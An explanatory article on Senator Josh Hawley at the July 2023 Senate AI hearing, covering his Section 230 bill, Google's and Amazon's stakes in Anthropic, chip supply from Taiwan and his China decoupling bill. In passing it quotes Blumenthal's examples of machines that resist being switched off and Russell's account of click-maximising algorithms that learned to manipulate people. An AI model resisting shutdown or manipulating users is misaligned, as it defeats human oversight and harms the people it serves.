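# Josh Hawley at the July 2023 Senate hearing on AI with Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell

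## The hearing and what Hawley said he wanted from it

On 25 July 2023, a US Senate subcommittee questioned Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell about how the federal government should regulate artificial intelligence. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member, the subcommittee's senior member from the minority party. He has since moved further from his own party on the subject. In *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* (March 2026), Axios counted his position on AI among the toughest in Congress.

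Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the hearing, which was held by the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. It ran from 3:07 to 5:22 p.m., according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Blumenthal swore in the witnesses, heard a short statement from each, and then gave senators seven-minute turns. Hawley took three turns, while Amy Klobuchar and Marsha Blackburn took one each.

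Blumenthal said he wanted to use the hearing to write "real laws, enforceable laws". He had already concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency for AI, and he listed licensing among the rules he hoped both parties would accept. Licensing would require companies to get government permission to develop or release certain AI systems. Hawley had listed licensing last among his own five principles the month before, but he did not mention it in his opening statement.

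The July hearing was the panel's second on AI that year, as Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office noted in *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). At the first, on 16 May, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told senators that Congress should create an agency that could grant and withdraw licences, as Axios reported in *Altman enjoys Hill honeymoon phase* (2023).

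Four days before the July hearing, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made promises to the Biden administration. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists promises to test systems before release, partly with independent experts, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to develop ways to mark AI-made content. Blumenthal praised the president for getting the promises but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

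Amodei had worked at OpenAI before he led Anthropic, a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models) with a reputation for caution. In *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023), Axios took this as a clue to why senators wanted to hear from him. He warned that within two to three years AI systems might fill in the missing steps in making biological weapons.

Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and founder of the research institute Mila, had won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. He told the senators that human-level AI, which researchers once thought decades or even centuries away, could arrive within a few years or decades.

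Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. He had spent most of the previous decade studying how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves.

All three witnesses had signed the one-sentence statement in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. They were therefore unlikely to tell the senators that such fears are overblown. A hearing with, say, a sceptical academic or someone from Meta (whose leaders had not signed) would have gone differently, so the witnesses' agreement is weaker evidence of agreement in the field than it may have seemed to the senators.

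### Hawley's opening statement

Blumenthal spoke first, about loss of control. His examples were machines that resist being turned off, engineered viruses, and an AI that responds to a nuclear attack that never happened. He said the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced people's nightmares. Hawley then used the word "nightmare" to describe something else.

Hawley described a bill he and the chairman had introduced in June, then named "workers; kids; consumers; and national security" as his priorities for legislation. He said safeguards should ensure that AI is actually good for the American people. He had no doubt that it would be good for Google, Microsoft and Meta, but said he was not interested "at all" in their profits.

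He then described his dystopia, in which "one or two or three corporations", each more or less its own government, control AI alongside the US government and foreign entities. He called this a massive transfer of power from the people to the powerful, and "the true nightmare". People usually call this worry concentration of control, where a few companies or governments decide how to build and use AI.

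In Hawley's scenario, the AI could do exactly what its owners ask, and he would still object because of who the owners are. His worry differs from most of what the witnesses had come to discuss, namely a terrorist with a capable model or a model that nobody can control. His opening statement does not mention extinction, biological weapons or runaway machines. The omission does not show that he dismissed these risks, since he used his last round of questions to ask the witnesses what they thought was most urgent.

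He then turned to social media. "It's all the same players," he said, again naming Google, Microsoft and Meta. This is only partly right about the AI industry. OpenAI and Anthropic were young companies that had never run a social network, and Hawley tied them to the larger companies because Google held a stake in Anthropic and Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI. The comparison works better as a complaint about Congress, which had let social media grow for years without passing the laws its own members kept proposing. Klobuchar, a Democrat, spoke next and agreed with him on that.

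(Russell also brought up social media that afternoon, for a different reason. Its algorithms, he said, had learned to manipulate people because their designers had told them to maximise clicks. His point was about machines with badly chosen goals, and it would hold whoever owned them.)

Hawley ended by asking whether the Senate's leadership would act, and stressed that he meant the leaders of both parties. He said that in his short time in the Senate he had heard plenty of talk about Big Tech but seen "absolutely zero movement" towards putting a serious bill to a vote.

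### The right to sue

Hawley put the June bill first in his statement because of a view about law he has long held. He told the hearing that Congress can give Americans "paper rights, parchment rights", but that those rights mean nothing to people who cannot get into court to enforce them.

Hawley wanted a private right of action, which is a legal right for individuals to sue a company themselves without waiting for a government agency. If only officials can enforce a law, and they are short of staff or too friendly with the industry, a company can break it and the person it harmed can do little except complain. Hawley told The Kansas City Star, in *Josh Hawley's solution to concerns about artificial intelligence?* (2023), that an individual right to sue generally works better than handing authority to agencies "who then get immediately captured by the industry".

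Blumenthal made nearly the same argument later in the hearing, though he also wanted an agency, with private lawsuits as a check on it. He asked the witnesses to endorse the idea and noted for the record that they were nodding.

Russell gave the example of federal rules that forbid robocalls to people on the national Do Not Call list. He roughly estimated that companies break those rules hundreds of billions of times a year, perhaps a trillion. The example shows well how a right can exist only on paper, but it is awkward for Hawley's remedy of letting people sue, because the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 already lets them sue over many such calls. A right to sue helps only if the victim can find the caller and the case is worth bringing.

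### What the June bill would have done

At the May hearing, Hawley asked Altman, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He suggested a statute creating "a federal right of action" for people harmed by the technology, according to his office's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity*. On 7 June he listed the same idea first among the five principles in his office's *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (2023). A week later he and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would deny Section 230 immunity for AI rather than create a right of action.

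Section 230 is the US law that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others. If a user posts a lie about someone on a social network, the victim can sue the user but usually not the network. The law also protects services that remove or restrict material they consider objectionable, as long as they act in good faith.

The bill, printed as the U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023), is less than a page long and makes only two additions to the law. The first is a paragraph under which nothing in Section 230, apart from the good-faith protection, may "impair or limit any claim" under federal or state law where the conduct at issue involves generative AI. The second defines generative AI as a system capable of producing new text, images, audio and other media from prompts or other data.

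The bill would have removed a legal defense without creating a new right to sue. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells its users that a schoolteacher has a criminal record. State defamation law already gives the teacher a claim, and the bill would have stopped the company from using Section 230 as a defense. But if a company trained a model on the teacher's family photographs without asking, in a state where no law forbids it, the teacher would have no claim even under the bill, because it contains no new duties for companies and no new damages.

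Hawley's account at the hearing went a good deal further than this text. He said the bill would guarantee every American the right to vindicate their privacy, their data protection and their children's safety in court, against any company that develops or deploys AI. Sen. Josh Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), had likewise said it would "empower" people to sue. Both descriptions fit the first of his June principles better than they fit the bill. (A bill that the two senators introduced in July 2025 did include a right to sue, over the use of personal data and copyrighted work in training, as St. Louis Public Radio (2025) reported.)

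Removing a legal shield can still matter a lot, because most American lawsuits over dangerous products rest on old, general state law. Hawley's favourite comparison was with Johnson & Johnson. People sued the company without needing a special statute on baby powder, and by his account it then stopped putting asbestos in the product.

It was unclear whether Section 230 protected AI companies in the first place. The law firm Proskauer set out the problem in *Generative AI Providers Subject to Reduced CDA Immunity Under Proposed Legislation* (2023), two days after the senators introduced the bill. A chatbot writes its own sentences, so a court might well treat the company as the author, and Section 230 does not protect authors. Or a court might decide that the model only rearranges what other people wrote, in which case the company could claim immunity. If the first reading is right, the bill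 would mostly have saved plaintiffs from having to argue that Section 230 didn't apply, but if the second is right, it would have let people bring claims that Section 230 had barred.

Hawley made two conflicting claims about Section 230 in a Senate debate in December 2023. He said he had asked AI executives whether it covered them and they had all said no. He also said that a parent whose child a chatbot had urged towards suicide could do nothing in court, because of the immunity. If the executives were right, that parent could already sue. The better argument for the bill is that nobody knew whether Section 230 applied, and Congress could settle the question in a paragraph instead of leaving families to litigate it.

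### What became of the bill

The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and the official status record at GovInfo (2023) lists no step after that. On 13 December 2023 Hawley tried to bypass the committee by asking for unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill at once unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023).

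In their exchange, printed in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), Cruz objected to the bill although he agreed that Section 230 was too broad. He complained that the committee had taken no testimony on the bill and had never debated it. He also argued that the bill would unleash trial lawyers on every company working with AI while the United States was in a race with China. He preferred to take immunity away for particular conduct, such as censorship.

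Hawley reminded Cruz that he had once recommended simply letting people sue. Cruz replied that he still liked liability as a tool, provided Congress targeted it. Hawley described the bill accurately that day when he said, "It just removes government protection."

Like Cruz, the R Street Institute (2023), a think tank, opposed the bill. Two days earlier it had joined a coalition letter that called the bill a threat to free expression and innovation. Proskauer had also noted the bill's broad wording, which could cover any online service with some generative AI built in, possibly more than its sponsors intended.

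The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In July 2023, Hawley had doubted the leaders of both parties, and the committee, under a Democratic majority, had indeed not acted on his bill. But the senator who blocked it was a fellow Republican who shared most of his complaints about Big Tech.

### The three rounds of questions

Hawley spent much of his opening statement on the lawsuit bill but almost none of his questioning. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published the day after the hearing, his office highlighted his questions about Big Tech's role in smaller AI companies, supply chains and the offshoring of jobs. Those questions made up his first two rounds, and in the third he asked for advice.

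| Round | Subject | Witness addressed | Answer in a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google's stake in Anthropic, and who controls AI | Amodei | Google is an investor but has no board seats |
| 2 | Chips, China and a possible invasion of Taiwan | Amodei, then Russell | A serious weak point, and new US factories are coming too slowly |
| 2 | Low-paid Kenyan workers behind ChatGPT | Amodei | Anthropic's methods need less of this labour |
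| 3 | What Congress should do right now | Russell, Bengio, Amodei | An agency and forced recalls; heavy spending on safety; compulsory testing |
| 3 | Property rights in personal data, and payment for its use | All three; only Bengio answered | Pay where an output closely matches a protected work |

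## Who controls AI: Hawley's questions about Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

Hawley began his first turn by asking Amodei, the only witness who ran an AI company, who controls AI and who is developing it. Amodei confirmed that Google was an investor in Anthropic but said it controlled no board seats. He couldn't remember the size of the stake but suspected "low double digits". Hawley then cited press reports of $300 million for at least 10%, and Amodei said those figures sounded broadly correct.

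The Financial Times had reported that the investment was made in late 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley presses Anthropic CEO over Google stake and influence*. At that price, Anthropic was worth about $3 billion.

Hawley then said Microsoft reportedly had a stake of nearly 49% in OpenAI. He also brought up press reports that Microsoft's money was one reason Amodei had left OpenAI. He told Amodei he could respond, but moved on without waiting for an answer.

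Hawley then asked why nobody had publicised Google's investment in Anthropic when it happened. Amodei said he could not speak to Google's decisions, and Hawley did not press him about Anthropic's. Amodei said that training a model takes a lot of chips, that the investment came with a commitment to spend money on Google's cloud, and that the relationship was "primarily focused on hardware" rather than on commerce or governance.

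Hawley asked whether there were plans to build Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, into Google Search. Amodei said that was not happening at the moment. When Hawley pointed out that he had asked about plans, Amodei said he couldn't speak to future possibilities.

Hawley then explained his worry about the idea. Earlier that afternoon, Russell had told the senators that a model could write disinformation tailored to one person and do the same for a million people before lunch. Hawley asked Amodei to imagine such a model with the voter files of millions of people, inside a search engine whose owner makes money by holding their attention. Amodei answered that Anthropic instructs Claude not to produce misinformation. Hawley asked whether Anthropic also told Claude not to "help massive companies make a profit".

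### What the 49% measured

Hawley said Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was not controlling but "awfully, awfully close". The 49% figure was a share of OpenAI's profits, whereas his description would fit 49% of the votes in an ordinary company. Semafor had reported in January 2023 that, under the proposed terms, Microsoft would take three quarters of the profits until it had recovered its investment, and would hold 49% after that. A nonprofit board controlled the company and Microsoft had no seat on it, so another two percentage points of the profits would not have given Microsoft control.

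Events in November 2023 supported Hawley's instinct more than his number. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, having told Microsoft only minutes beforehand. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. Microsoft had no vote on the dismissal, but its money and computers made it much easier for everyone else to defy the board.

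OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left Microsoft with about 27% of the for-profit company. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% and appoints the board, as Pritchard (2026) explains in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*. Any shares issued since then would have lowered both percentages. Microsoft also has a good deal to lose if the relationship fails. OpenAI brought it $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*.

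### Constitutional AI as an answer

Amodei's main defence was constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles, with an AI model doing much of the judging. In the version Anthropic's researchers published in December 2022, the chatbot writes an answer, criticises it using a principle, and rewrites it. The researchers train the chatbot on the rewritten answers. Then a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. The researchers use those choices to train a scoring model, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score well.

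He told Hawley that the principles discourage misinformation, political bias in any direction and the disclosure of personal information, and he admitted repeatedly that the method was imperfect. (In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript he also says that Anthropic does not train on publicly available information. That was presumably a slip, since Anthropic's own documentation for Claude 2 listed public internet text among its training data.)

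Amodei never answered yes or no to the question about profits. The true answer was almost certainly no, because an assistant that refused to help large companies make money would have few business customers. A better question is whether a company could use Claude to hold people's attention against their own interests. Anthropic has since addressed this in the constitution it published in January 2026, where it tells Claude not to encourage kinds of engagement or reliance that people would not endorse on reflection, and not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

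In 2023, Hawley replied that he appreciated that Amodei wanted ethical models, but that what is ethical is "in the eye of the beholder" and depends on who controls the technology. He said Google or Microsoft might consider it perfectly ethical to hold the attention of as many consumers as possible for as long as possible, and would call it business. His reply also applies to the newer document, Claude's constitution, because Anthropic wrote it and whoever controls Anthropic can rewrite it.

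### The argument, premise by premise

Put in order, Hawley's case looks like this:

1. A few very large companies finance the labs that build the leading models.
2. Those companies make their money from people's attention.
3. A persuasive model inside a search engine would add to that power.
4. Whoever controls a model decides what counts as ethical for it.

If all four hold, a lab's good principles last only as long as the people in control want them to.

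Amodei conceded the facts about Google's financing of Anthropic. Not all of Anthropic's money came from Big Tech, since the crypto exchange FTX had invested $500 million before it collapsed in 2022. But Hawley's description has since become more accurate. Amazon, which nobody mentioned in this exchange, announced its first investment two months after the hearing. By November 2026, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

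The claim about attention is weaker. It fits Meta well but Microsoft poorly, because Microsoft earns most of its money from software and cloud services. Hawley said Google wants to keep people "searching and scrolling", which sounds more like a social media feed than a search engine. Google's search engine typically makes money when someone clicks an advertisement and leaves. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic has no advertising business. But OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026, so a lab can enter the attention business without a search company owning it.

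Amodei did not dispute that a model inside search would be powerful. He said only that Google wasn't using Claude that way.

Amodei had no real answer to Hawley's strongest point, which was about who decides what is ethical. Hawley was asking who chooses a model's principles, but Amodei kept explaining how Anthropic gets a model to follow them. Still, the point only counts against Google if Google controls Anthropic, and Amodei had said at the start that Google had no board seats. Hawley never showed how a minority stake (less than half of a company, with or without votes) would let Google change Claude's principles.

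Hawley called control of AI by a handful of companies and governments "a huge, huge problem" and said the senators would have to think hard about it, but he did not propose a remedy in this exchange. He didn't mention the bill he had introduced in 2021 to ban acquisitions by any company worth more than $100 billion.

### Four kinds of influence over Anthropic

Google could influence Anthropic by owning part of it, voting on its affairs, supplying its computing power, or acting as an intermediary between it and its customers. Hawley asked mostly about ownership. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 provides figures for all four. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the voting arrangements. Most of the other 2026 figures come from the final prospectus, as reported by Lichtenberg, and the Microsoft figure comes from Sean's *Anthropic's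 IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

| Kind of influence | 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Google: at least 10%, by press reports | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4% |
| Votes and board seats | Google: no board seats | Amazon and Google: non-voting shares; founders' company: 50.1% of votes on most matters |
| Computing power | A commitment to spend on Google's cloud | Minimum commitments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft |
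| Access to customers | 11% of revenue came through cloud marketplaces | 44% in the first nine months of the year |

Google's percentage stake in Anthropic has changed little since the hearing, though at the offering price its shares were worth about $147 billion. The preliminary filing had projected stakes of 14.7% for Amazon and 13.7% for Google (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted all of them, but it can convert them only while its stake is at or below 12%. Amazon could have waived that limit for the listing but chose not to.

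None of this ownership carries ordinary voting rights. The seven co-founders, through a company they organised, hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and, together with the employees, can overrule the trust.

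Amodei's reply about board seats is still accurate, and Google cannot vote to change Claude's constitution. But this should only partly reassure someone who shares Hawley's worries. His opening warning was about a few corporations that behave like governments, and the arrangement that keeps Google out still concentrates power by giving seven people lasting control.

The hardware relationship, which Amodei had presented as the harmless part of the deal, now looks like the part that gives Google the most leverage. Anthropic must pay Google a minimum amount through July 2033 whether or not it uses the computers, although Sean notes that the money is due only as Google delivers the capacity. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies might put their own needs first, or those of competitors they have invested in. A lab that can't get enough chips falls behind, whatever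 its voting rules are. But Anthropic now buys from all three big cloud companies, which should weaken each one's hold on it.

Anthropic's dependence on the cloud companies for sales has grown even faster. Many customers buy Claude through their Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts, and the cloud company keeps a fee. Those fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Lichtenberg cites. The arrangement also lets the cloud companies see Anthropic's prices and terms, while they sell their own models to many of the same customers.

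Google could use all this to slow Anthropic down, take more of its revenue or steer customers towards Google's own models. That would give Google power over a competitor, but Hawley described a different danger, in which Google uses Claude against the public.

### Google did not need Claude

Google did combine its own generative model with search. In May 2024, it launched AI Overviews in the United States, which shows summaries generated by its Gemini models at the top of search results. It later added advertisements to the summaries, and in 2025 it added a mode in which people can hold a conversation with the search engine.

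Google already had a chatbot called Bard, and in May 2023, two months before Hawley asked Amodei about Claude, it began a public test of AI-written search results. Hawley was right about where search was going, but he asked about Anthropic's model instead of Google's. Forcing Google to sell its stake in Anthropic would not have stopped it from adding AI-written results to search.

No public evidence has emerged that Google used Gemini in search to target voters the way Hawley imagined. In 2024 Google restricted what its chatbot would say about elections. Hawley could fairly answer that Google made this decision itself and could reverse it.

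### What the competition authorities found

The US Federal Trade Commission studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the investors had obtained rights to share in revenue and, in some cases, to be consulted or to exercise some control. OpenAI and Anthropic had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff worried that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get chips and skilled people, make it harder for a lab to switch cloud providers, and give the investors sensitive information about the labs.

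The report supports Hawley's suspicion that an investor without a board seat can still influence a company's decisions, though it did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. According to Lichtenberg, Lina Khan, who chaired the commission when it opened the inquiry, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority considered the narrower question of whether the deals gave the investors enough influence to count as mergers. In November 2024 it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft did have material influence over OpenAI but that this influence had not increased to control, so there was no new merger to investigate. Hawley's phrase "not controlling, but awfully close" summarizes the second decision fairly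 well, although he based it on an incorrect figure.

In the US government's case against Google over search, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. The Justice Department then asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, but dropped the request in March 2025. In his September 2025 remedies decision, Mehta barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini app as well as for search. This ban is more relevant to Hawley's fear than a forced sale would have been, because it affects how Google's own model reaches users.

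### Would licensing make it worse?

Both senators had licensing on their lists, but a common objection is that it would protect the companies Hawley distrusted. Google can pay for years of tests and lawyers more easily than a new company can, and it can lobby the agency that writes the rules. The objection gained force because Altman, whose company was ahead at the time, favoured licensing. Supporters can reply that a licence need only cover the most powerful models, which small companies can't afford to train anyway. That answers the complaint about small start-ups, but three or four licensed companies could still be left with no new challengers.

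Bengio saw the problem, although Hawley did not ask him about it in this round. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he recommended that only licensed people and organisations have access to the most capable models and their code, much as only a few people are allowed to fly passenger jets. But he also asked how governments could limit access without concentrating power in "a few unelected individuals and/or large profit-driven companies". These aims conflict, because limiting access reduces the number of people who could misuse a model but also the number who share the power it brings.

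He answered that "a substantial fraction" of the licensed organisations should be bound to spread the benefits, through public funding, global public-good objectives or both. He did not say how large the fraction should be or who would check. Anthropic could argue that it already qualifies under this wording, because it is a public benefit corporation, which the law requires to balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. It still owes at least $276 billion to three of the largest companies in the world.

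Public funding would do more to free a lab from Google or Microsoft, but it would be expensive. Russell told the senators that about $10 billion a month was going into start-ups trying to build human-level AI, roughly ten times the National Science Foundation's budget for all of science. By his figures, giving a public lab a tenth of that money would have cost as much as the foundation's entire budget.

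## Dependence on foreign chips and foreign labour

In his second turn, Hawley moved from the companies that own AI to what they buy abroad. He started from Amodei's first recommendation to Congress, that the United States "must secure the AI supply chain". The term covers everything needed to produce an AI system, from chipmaking machines and chips to human labelling work and the stored model. Hawley asked about chips, most of which come from Taiwan, and about people in Kenya who had prepared training data for ChatGPT. He and Amodei had different ideas about how to secure the supply chain.

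### What goes out and what comes in

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, listed three things to keep away from "bad actors": chipmaking machines, the chips that train AI models, and the trained models. A model can leave the country through theft or an uncontrolled release, so he wanted strict cybersecurity standards for companies like his own. He argued that keeping the technology from rivals would give the United States time to impose rigorous standards on its own companies without losing its lead.

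Hawley was worried about American companies' dependence on imports. If they need parts from China, or chips from Taiwan, which China might seize, Beijing can cut them off. Securing these supplies requires different measures from protecting American technology. A ban on selling chips to China doesn't help an American lab that can't get any, and a new chip factory in Arizona doesn't stop anyone from stealing a model.

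Hawley asked where most of the chips are made, and Amodei replied with a list of bottlenecks in AI production. Hawley asked again, and Amodei eventually named TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs. He thought companies such as Nvidia then turned TSMC's chips into finished processors, though he didn't know where. (Nvidia designs its chips but has no chip factories. TSMC makes its leading AI processors and also does much of the packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory.)

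Hawley then asked whether Congress should limit or even ban components made in China. Amodei said he didn't know much about that and suggested thinking "a little bit in the other direction", about whether American products end up in the wrong places. His example was a government or criminal group stealing a model that had cost millions of dollars to train. This was a sensible point, but it didn't answer Hawley's question. Without pointing this out, Hawley said he would approach the problem from a different angle.

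### If China invaded Taiwan

Hawley asked the witnesses to imagine that China invaded Taiwan and succeeded. Amodei said that a very large fraction of chips pass through Taiwan at some stage, and called the island a "hot spot". Russell said that TSMC and Intel were building factories elsewhere but that this was taking time, and that if the invasion happened tomorrow "we would be in a huge amount of trouble".

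Russell added that, as he understood it, there were plans to sabotage all of TSMC's operations in Taiwan if China invaded, so China would not simply take over the capacity. He did not say whose plans they were or how he knew. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that supplies TSMC's most advanced machines, could disable those machines remotely. That makes Russell's conclusion more believable, although disabling machines is much less drastic than sabotaging every factory.

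Hawley replied that sabotage would be the best case and might leave the whole world "in the dark". He then called for "strategic decoupling" from China wherever possible in the supply chain. Decoupling means deliberately ending reliance on another country for parts, production or trade.

Decoupling from China would not protect the chip supply in Hawley's scenario, because the United States could stop all trade with China and still lose its main source of AI chips as soon as China invaded Taiwan. More factories outside Taiwan would help, as would anything that made China less likely to attack. Decoupling could make an attack slightly more tempting, since China would have less American trade to lose.

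Hawley's worry about Chinese components is better founded, because China can restrict supplies without invading another country. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and some chipmaking equipment, and American companies had few other suppliers.

### Amodei's timetable

Amodei then returned to Russell's point and said that moving chip production to the United States "needs to be faster". He expected some "very scary applications" of AI within two to three years but thought the factories would take five to seven. He asked the others to correct him if he was wrong, and nobody did.

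Counted from July 2023, the dangerous applications would arrive between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and the factories between mid-2028 and mid-2030, which is two to five years too late.

Amodei used this gap to argue for building faster. But a government can't easily shorten the construction of an industry by five years, though it can write an export rule or a security standard in months. If his dates were right, new factories would matter mainly for whatever came after 2028, so the dates supported his own version of supply chain security better than Hawley's.

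TSMC's first Arizona factory provides a rough test of the second estimate. TSMC announced the factory in May 2020. Five days before the hearing, it postponed the start of production to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers, but volume production began in late 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement and slightly faster than Amodei's range. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the plant's first wafer of Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's leading AI processors.

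When they presented that wafer, though, the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so losing Taiwan would have stopped the Arizona chips as well. TSMC planned to start making a more advanced generation in Arizona in 2027. In 2025, Intel cancelled its German plant, which Russell had mentioned as part of the move away from Taiwan.

Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2024 that Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processor chips in 2022, and that the United States had none. They expected the American share to reach 28% by 2032. A single figure for 2026 would be misleading because a chip can start in Arizona and finish in Taiwan. But Taiwan still makes the large majority of leading AI chips, so Russell could give much the same answer about an invasion today.

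### Selling chips to China

The United States had restricted sales of top AI chips to China since October 2022, nine months before the hearing. Anthropic has kept pressing for tight limits. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. (Anthropic also gains commercially if Chinese competitors can't get chips, which doesn't make the argument wrong.)

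In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an older but still powerful chip, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Blackwell chips stayed off limits. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said the official in charge of export controls had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

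On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at data centres outside China. Exporters will need licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that lists them as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. The rule is meant to stop Chinese customers from using chips in those countries over the internet. The US government is therefore approving some chip sales to Chinese companies while making it harder for them to rent similar computing power in Malaysia.

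On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he said he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also complained about Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

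POPVOX's *Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* lists the committee's 24 members, and Hawley is not among them. Scott's opening statement was about American chips reaching China, which Amodei had tried to discuss when Hawley asked him about Chinese parts.

### Hawley's decoupling bill

Hawley turned his call for decoupling into a bill on 29 January 2025, two days after American technology shares fell sharply over a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In his office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, he said that American economic superiority meant "cutting China off from American ingenuity". The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* contains four main bans.

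| What the bill would ban | When the ban would start | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Importing AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China | 180 days after enactment | Export-control penalties, including up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations |
| Exporting such technology or intellectual property to China | 180 days after enactment | The same |
| AI research in China, or with or for Chinese companies, universities or government bodies | No delay specified | Fines of up to $100 million for organisations and $1 million for individuals; loss of federal contracts and grants |
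| Owning part of, or lending to, Chinese AI companies that assist military programmes or surveillance, or are implicated in human rights abuses | One year after enactment | Penalties under the law on economic sanctions |

The bill's import ban addresses Hawley's question to Amodei about Chinese components, and its export ban covers what Amodei had wanted to discuss instead. But the bill would do nothing about Taiwan, because its definition of China includes Hong Kong and Macau but not Taiwan, it doesn't mention Taiwanese chips, and it provides no money for factories.

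In *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, Gupta and Reddie (2025) first object to the bill's definitions. The bill defines AI to include any software that uses computation to determine outcomes, collect data or interact with people. This would include a weather forecasting program, and Gupta and Reddie say it covers all software in existence.

They also argue that the import ban would be nearly impossible to obey. Engineers at Chinese organisations have contributed to PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building neural networks, and American companies build products on it. To comply, a company would have to find out which parts of its software came from China. As they read it, the export ban could apply to an American researcher who posts code online if someone at a Chinese university downloads it. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations and might exempt published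 code, but nothing in the bill requires it to.

The investment rule applies only to Chinese companies with the military, surveillance or human rights connections shown in the table, so Gupta and Reddie overstate one objection when they call it a blanket ban. They are still right to worry about laboratories such as Microsoft Research Asia, because the separate ban on research in China would cover them. They also found that 19% of American AI papers have a Chinese co-author, while 10% of Chinese papers have an American one. This suggests that American researchers would lose more from the research ban, at least as a share of their work.

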